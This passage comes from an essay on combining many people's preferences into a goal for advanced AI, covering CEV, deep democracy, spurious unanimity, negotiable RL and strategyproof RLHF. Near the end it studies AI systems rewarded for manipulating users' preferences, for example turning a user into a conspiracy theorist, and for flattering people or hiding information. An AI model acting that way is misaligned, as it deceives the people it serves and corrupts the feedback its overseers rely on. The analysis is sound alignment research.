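Adopting this rule means giving up the idea of doing what the group wants. Cederborg illustrates this with Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to stay that way. Everyone else would like the AI to change him, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody objects on grounds of rights or autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants has to change Dave, while one that gives him a real say over wishes about him has to leave him alone. Cederborg thinks such a say is necessary for safety, but doesn't claim it is enough.

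Ignoring malicious preferences probably isn't enough. A fanatic who believes that forced conversion would save Steve's soul is concerned for his well-being, so the AI might count that wish. And 51 people who want all the wealth may have no preference about Steve, but they would still leave him with nothing. Protecting him from them would require rights to property or a minimum income, and someone would have to decide how much to guarantee.

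The designers also could not discard every preference about other people. Stanford's examples of such "nosy" preferences include not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb and wanting others to be treated fairly. Discarding them all would mean ignoring a majority's concern for fairness, which is one of a minority's best protections.

### Deep democracy and trade

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025), Tyler John proposes aligning AI with a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". Any change in what one person values, or in how much she values it, could affect the result. A bare majority then couldn't get its way on everything, and even someone with very unusual values would see some of them realised.

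John recommends deep democracy as the next-best option for people who can't align AI with their own values, or who think it would be wrong to try. If everyone tried, they might race to build AI first and destroy a great deal of value. Deep democracy also spreads moral risk, because the future doesn't depend on one moral theory that might be mistaken. John adds that a few kinds of outcome may be astronomically more valuable than the others. A future with room for everyone's values would probably contain some of them, while one based on a single view might contain none.

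Compromise can work well when people care about different things. Suppose 1% of people care most about the suffering of wild animals and 49% want wilderness to spread. A simple vote would ignore the 1%, but a system that considered how strongly people hold their preferences could create wilderness in which fewer animals suffer, while still giving the 49% most of what they want.

The idea's weakness is that "responsive to everyone's values" names a goal but not a method. Almost nobody would object to it until someone chose a particular system, and each system has drawbacks. John mentions quadratic voting and bargaining theory as attempts to achieve this goal.

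In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and n votes on an issue cost n² credits. Suppose everyone has 100 credits to spend across many issues. Each of the 51 majority members cares little about persecution and spends one credit on it, while each of the 49 minority members spends 81 and gets nine votes. The minority wins by 441 votes to 51. But if the only issue is which world to create, everyone spends all their credits on it and gets ten votes, so the majority wins by 510 to 490.

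A standard solution from bargaining theory, due to John Nash, is to choose the outcome with the highest product of people's gains over some default. A world that gave anyone no gain would score zero, which protects minorities well. But the result depends heavily on the default. If a dam would give Ann a gain of 3 and Bill a gain of 8, and a park would give each of them 5, the park wins by 25 to 24. If the default were instead 100 units worse for Ann and the same for Bill, the dam would win by 824 to 525. People who are happy with the default can also hold out for more. And Nash's method allows only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the default, so with billions of people there may be none to choose from.

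Ordinary trade may already do much of what deep democracy is meant to do. People spend most on what they care about most, and they don't need an AI to infer their values or a rule to combine them. Lewd and Prude could settle their dispute by contract. People with rare tastes can usually buy what they want without persuading a majority. Even countries, which have no government above them, mostly prefer bargaining to war because war harms both sides so much.

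But trade gives people influence in proportion to what they own. It would represent everyone's values fairly only if wealth were roughly equal, so its defenders may need to support a great deal of redistribution. Children, animals and future people have nothing to trade with. Trade also relies on property rights, which a hostile majority could abolish. And some choices are hard to divide. Whether the valley gets a dam, a park or farms, everyone who lives there gets the same one, so some people may leave their neighbours to pay for it.

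## Mistaken beliefs, strategic answers and changing preferences

People sometimes agree about what to do only because they disagree about what will happen. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which means dying, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects

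0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

from fighting, and 0 from staying at home. Both therefore prefer to fight. But one of them will die, so their two values will add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they call it off. They can't both be right about the odds, because their chances of winning can't add up to 170%.

If an AI asked only which action people prefer, it would find that nobody opposes the duel. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity, where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his main example, a poor country could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want their old way of life to end, and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in foreign goods and techniques. The rest love the old way of life, and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least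 one group is wrong about what it will do.

Mongin argues that such agreement gives an outsider no reason to pay for the bridge. It gives no reason to refuse either. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. The people in these examples can all be rational. Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities to some event and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways would both accept infinitely many gambles for opposite reasons.

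### Combining beliefs as well as values

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When they don't, an AI could average people's beliefs to get a forecast and average their utilities to get a goal. In the duel, the average belief gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and the average utility of a duel is −2 whoever wins. The AI would therefore call off a duel that both men want.

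In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that this conflict is general. Suppose a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, it accepts any probability they all agree on, and it never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. Then the group's beliefs must be those of a single member.

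The duel shows why. The first man's forecast gives him an expected utility of 0.10 from fighting and gives his opponent 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.10. An AI that used this forecast and added up both men's utilities would approve the duel only if it gave the first man at least 41 times as much weight as the second. The required ratio grows without limit as the men's confidence falls towards five-sixths, where they stop wanting to fight.

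Gilboa and colleagues respond that society should follow a shared preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's utilities must then be a weighted combination of its members' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted combination of their beliefs. The AI can therefore average both, and the duel is no longer an objection to doing so.

But even a belief that everyone shares can be misleading. Mongin describes an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 5% are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then judge whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Only someone who drew a white ball will think an odd total is more likely, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both people report that belief, an observer who knows the rules can work out that both drew white balls, so the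 total is two. Each person thinks the probability of an even total is 5%, so the average of their beliefs is also 5%, but the observer can be certain that the total is even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would abandon if they shared their private information. An AI should therefore treat people's beliefs as evidence about the facts rather than simply average them.

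### Asking about worlds instead of actions

The proposal in its simplest form avoids much of this trouble because it relies on people's preferences about worlds. A complete world state includes who won the duel and how the bridge affected the old way of life. The AI can learn how people value those outcomes and make its own forecast of which outcome each action would lead to. If it thinks the two men are evenly matched, it calculates that each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 from the duel, so fighting isn't worthwhile by either man's values.

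The same method could change a majority. Suppose 60 people in 100 support the dam, 20 of them only because they think it will halve their electricity bills. If the AI knows that bills would stay the same, it will ask those 20 whether they would still prefer the dam without the savings. If they then prefer the park, the majority shifts from 60 to 40 for the dam to 60 to 40 against it.

But the AI needs more than rankings to use its own forecast. A man who valued losing at −0.5 would rank the three outcomes of the duel as the two gentlemen do, but he would fight at even odds. The AI also has to separate what people want from what they believe, which it can't do from behaviour alone. A man who turns up for the duel may be confident of winning or may not much mind dying, just as Alice may have called Bob's bet for opposite reasons in the poker example.

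People may object to an AI that overrules a choice they all made. If its forecasts are much better than theirs, its decision will usually leave them better off, but they may have no way to check.

### Agreements between people with different beliefs

The computer scientist Andrew Critch took the opposite approach, judging each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), he asked what instructions people with different beliefs should give a machine that will act for all of them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the answer with a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0.

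If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy. Critch and Russell prove that, if no other policy is to be better for one person without being worse for another, the robot must always choose the action a that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁(a) + w₂ × P₂ × E₂(a).

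Here w₁ and w₂ are the two people's starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first person initially assigned to what the robot has since observed, and E₁(a) is her expected utility from a once her beliefs are updated on the same observations. P₂ and E₂(a) are defined the same way for the second person. So a person gains influence when events match her expectations.

With equal starting weights and a red cake, giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting the cake scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving Bob everything scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. If each person had been only 60% sure, giving Alice everything would score 18 and splitting would still score 20, so the robot would split the cake. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed pair of weights can give both people their 27. When people share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's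 weighted sum.

The cake bet is a case of spurious unanimity. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Mongin would give the agreement no weight, but Critch and Russell have a practical reason for honouring it. Two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build their own are more likely to share if each judges that it will do well. The argument assumes that the countries already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that the loser will keep to the deal after the bets are settled.

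Using this result to act for all of humanity would lead far from majority rule. Suppose a woman assigns each of 20 successive observations twice the probability that her neighbour does. Her influence relative to his then grows by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Even if everyone started with equal weight, the best forecasters could end up with nearly all the influence, including on questions such as whether the valley should have a park, where forecasting skill gives nobody a better claim.

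### What people would want if they knew more

Under CEV, the AI would correct people's mistakes before combining their wishes. Arbital describes three kinds of correction. The first is more knowledge, such as which box holds Fred's diamond. The second is exposure to more arguments, such as a long talk that might put someone off revenge. The third is more self-knowledge and some extra self-control. For example, a man who wants to outlaw green shoes might change his mind if he saw how much his campaign was driven by bitterness towards the people who wear them.

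This would deal with the duel, because both men would know the same odds. It also goes further than using the AI's own forecasts, since arguments and self-knowledge can change how people rank the worlds themselves. The man with the grudge, for example, isn't mistaken about what a world without green shoes would be like, so a better forecast wouldn't change his ranking.

Extrapolating a person is difficult because there are many ways to do it. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden, and that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. For the man with the Doritos, one answer to that question strengthens his wish to eat well, and another frees him from guilt about snacks.

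The order in which people hear arguments could also matter. Suppose 45 people in 100 would prefer the dam however long they thought about it, 40 would prefer the park, and the other 15 would side with whichever argument they heard first. If the AI presents the case for the dam first, the dam wins by 60 to 40. If it starts with the park, the park wins by 55 to 45. Both majorities have heard all the arguments, and which one the AI finds depends on the method its designers chose.

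CEV avoids some of these choices by leaving alone any matter on which extrapolated wishes diverge. If they diverge on everything, Arbital suggests, the designers have probably chosen a silly method and should rethink it. But they can't keep revising it until the results look right, because, as Arbital notes, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The majority proposal can't leave the valley alone, because it has to pick a world even when a small change of method would reverse the majority.

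A more idealised version of a person may also be a worse judge of an ordinary life. A commenter on the Arbital page mentions an objection from Sobel, in which someone's perfected self finds her actual life so inferior that it recommends she die. The commenter suggests giving the idealised version only the knowledge and skills that she could have acquired with enough time and resources. That may prevent the extreme result, but someone still has to set the limit.

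Knowing more may not make people kinder, either. Arbital describes a scenario in which 90% of humanity, even after a reasonable extrapolation of their wishes, would accept a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and using those to accept or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would, given unchecked power, ignore everyone else. If that fails too, the AI shuts down.

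The contributors don't inspect the result themselves, because they might be tempted to override it. Arbital suggests that ancient Greeks who inspected their own result might have been horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle. The safeguard would still give a small group a veto that nobody else has.

### Gaining by misreporting

Besides being mistaken, people may lie about their preferences if lying gets them a better result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this can happen under almost every voting rule. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking. Either such a rule always follows one particular voter, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

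Under the Borda count, for example, the park beats the dam in the original valley by seven points to six. If two of the three dam supporters falsely rank the park last, the park falls to five points, the farms rise to four and the dam wins with six. Lying does these two voters no harm, because the farms still have too few points to win.

A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, so each comparison in the proposal is safe from strategic lying on its own, but a series of comparisons is not. In the valley cycle, Ann prefers the dam to the park and the park to the farms. Suppose the AI compares the dam with the park and then the winner with the farms. If everyone is honest, the dam wins the first vote and the farms win the second, which is Ann's worst outcome. If she pretends to prefer the park in the first vote, the park wins both votes and she gets her second choice.

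The theorem concerns submitted rankings, but people can also be strategic when an AI reads their behaviour instead. Once they know that their behaviour counts, they can use it to influence the result. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studies people who change what they do online to shape what an algorithm will show them later. Many do this to help the algorithm learn what they really like. But their clicks still depend partly on how they think the algorithm works, so an AI that took every click at face value would misread them.

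Behaviour is at least harder to fake than a vote. To convince the AI that she hates the park, a dam supporter might have to stop going there, and among billions of people this would almost never change the outcome. A large movement, or a government that punished people for visiting parks, would be more likely to change it.

The theorem would no longer apply if the AI could discover what people really wanted however they behaved, because pretending would have no effect. Watching them would not be enough, since the same behaviour fits many different preferences. The AI could rely on records made before anyone knew about the project, which nobody could have faked to influence it. But those records would contain little about worlds nobody had yet imagined.

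### Strategic answers in AI training

Developers who train AI on human feedback already have this problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who answer comparisons strategically to steer the trained model towards their own preferences. In one example, a person who disagrees with everyone else greatly exaggerates how much she cares about a feature that nobody values. The resulting model can be almost worthless to the group, even though everyone else answered honestly.

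They also prove that if a training method ensures that none of k people can ever gain by misreporting, then in the worst case the model achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, or a thousandth for a thousand people. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A method that always follows one person does badly when everyone else wants something different, and a method that always chooses between the same two options does badly when both are nearly worthless.

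Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore try only to reduce what people can gain by lying. Their method estimates each person's weights separately, along with the uncertainty in the estimate, and takes the median of each weight across people. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. One person's exaggeration can't move a median very far. If the features of the model's behaviour can vary independently, the maximum gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person answers. But a median can leave a minority with nothing, as it did in the two-group model described earlier.

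In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) restrict the preferences people can have, which allows more methods that give no one a reason to lie. They assume that a person's utility for any response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that her total utility is the sum of her utilities over all the questions the model faces. The model can then settle each question by a vote that ignores how strongly people feel. People gain nothing by lying, because voting against their own preference on one question can't help them on another.

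In the same framework, they show that standard training has roughly the same effect, on average, as answering each question by picking a random person and copying her answer, if the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. This rewards exaggeration. Someone who slightly prefers x might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but she can pull the model further towards x by choosing it every time. If people always choose what they prefer anyway, they have no incentive to lie, because they can't exaggerate any further.

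But Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that following randomly chosen people can lose almost all of the achievable utility when a few people care intensely and most care slightly. They found only limited losses in four sets of real answers, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language models' responses. The closest equivalent for choosing a world would be a vote on each of its features. People with separable preferences would have no reason to lie in such a vote, but the result could still be a world that most of them like less than its exact opposite, as in Anscombe's paradox.

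Paying people is another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them against a right answer, in some cases by comparing each person's answer with other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. Payments suit this proposal especially badly, because one large enough to matter to someone choosing the future of the world would itself change which world she got.

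People can give misleading answers without lying. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in 18.6% of cases, removing highly inconsistent respondents reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful. Those respondents may have had no settled preference to report.

### When the AI changes what people want

Even honest and well-informed preferences may change once an AI starts to act on them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more.

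Showing Bob a conspiracy theory is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. If an AI scores each showing by Bob's preferences at the time, its running total is −100 after the first showing, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. Over three steps or more, its best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for a broad class of cases with one irreversible change. If the AI could please the changed person more, on average, than the original one, it will have an incentive to change him over a long enough period.

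They compared eight goals that an AI could have when preferences change. None works well in every case.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Preferences at the end | It gains from any manipulation that people approve of afterwards |
| Preferences at the start | It locks in present views, and may make people miserable later |
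| Preferences people would have had without the AI | It can't help people develop better ones |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The immediate response only | It still gains from quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences, as in CEV | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set the person could come to have, so that none does worse than if the AI did nothing | It may be able to do nothing at all |

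Recommendation algorithms that maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first of these goals. Standard training of language models resembles the second, because people judge a response after reading it. The model can then be rewarded for flattering them or hiding information, as long as they approve at the end.

Satisfying people's original preferences can also go wrong, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that followed this ambition would push him into poetry. Once he was a poet he would hate it, but the AI would keep encouraging him because he had originally wanted it.

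The last goal in the table protects people from both kinds of mistake, but it has the same weakness as the rule against making anyone worse off. Bob's original self and his converted self disagree about everything the AI could do, so the AI can only leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can apply to influence most of us would welcome. Bob might dread therapy now, for instance, but be glad of it later. This case is mathematically identical to the one with the conspiracy theories, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. Their analysis already assumes that the AI knows every set of preferences a person might come to have and what would lead to each, so better predictions wouldn't remove the need for that judgment. A later review by An and Du lists a related problem in AI training, which is that systems already in use can change the feedback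 developers collect for the next ones.

### Present, later or reflective preferences

Majorities can change in the same way. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the dam today and 40 prefer the park, but people grow attached to whatever they live with. After 20 years, 85 would prefer the dam if it had been built, while 95 would prefer the park if it had been created instead. An AI that follows present preferences would build the dam, and one that tries to maximise later approval would create the park.

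Present preferences have the advantage that the AI hasn't yet had a chance to shape them. But people may not know what living in each world would be like, and those who come to regret the dam couldn't correct the choice if the AI kept following the original vote. Later preferences reflect experience, but in this example they mostly show that people get used to the world they live in. The fact that 95 people like their park doesn't prove that it was the better choice, because 85 would have been just as happy to keep their dam. An AI that maximised later approval would also have a reason to seek worlds that make people easy to satisfy.

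The AI also could not avoid this problem by predicting what people would come to want if it left them alone. Arbital objects that a civilisation without the AI's help might accidentally ruin its own judgment, for example by altering people's brains until they were blissfully content with anything.

Reflective preferences, the ones people would have after learning and thinking more, come closest to distinguishing good influence from bad. Bob would probably reject the conspiracy theories if he understood how they had changed him, and he might accept the therapy. But the AI would have to extrapolate these preferences, and its method could determine whether the dam or the park wins.

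People could also state in advance how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't yet express preferences of this kind directly. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Her first request was a statement of this kind, but it doesn't settle which instruction the AI should follow.

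A further question is whose wishes about influence should count when many people are involved. Suppose 51% of people want the AI to talk the other 49% into sharing their views. If a majority could authorise this, the AI could turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity and then cite their agreement as justification. Letting each person decide how the AI may influence her would prevent this only if the majority couldn't overrule her.
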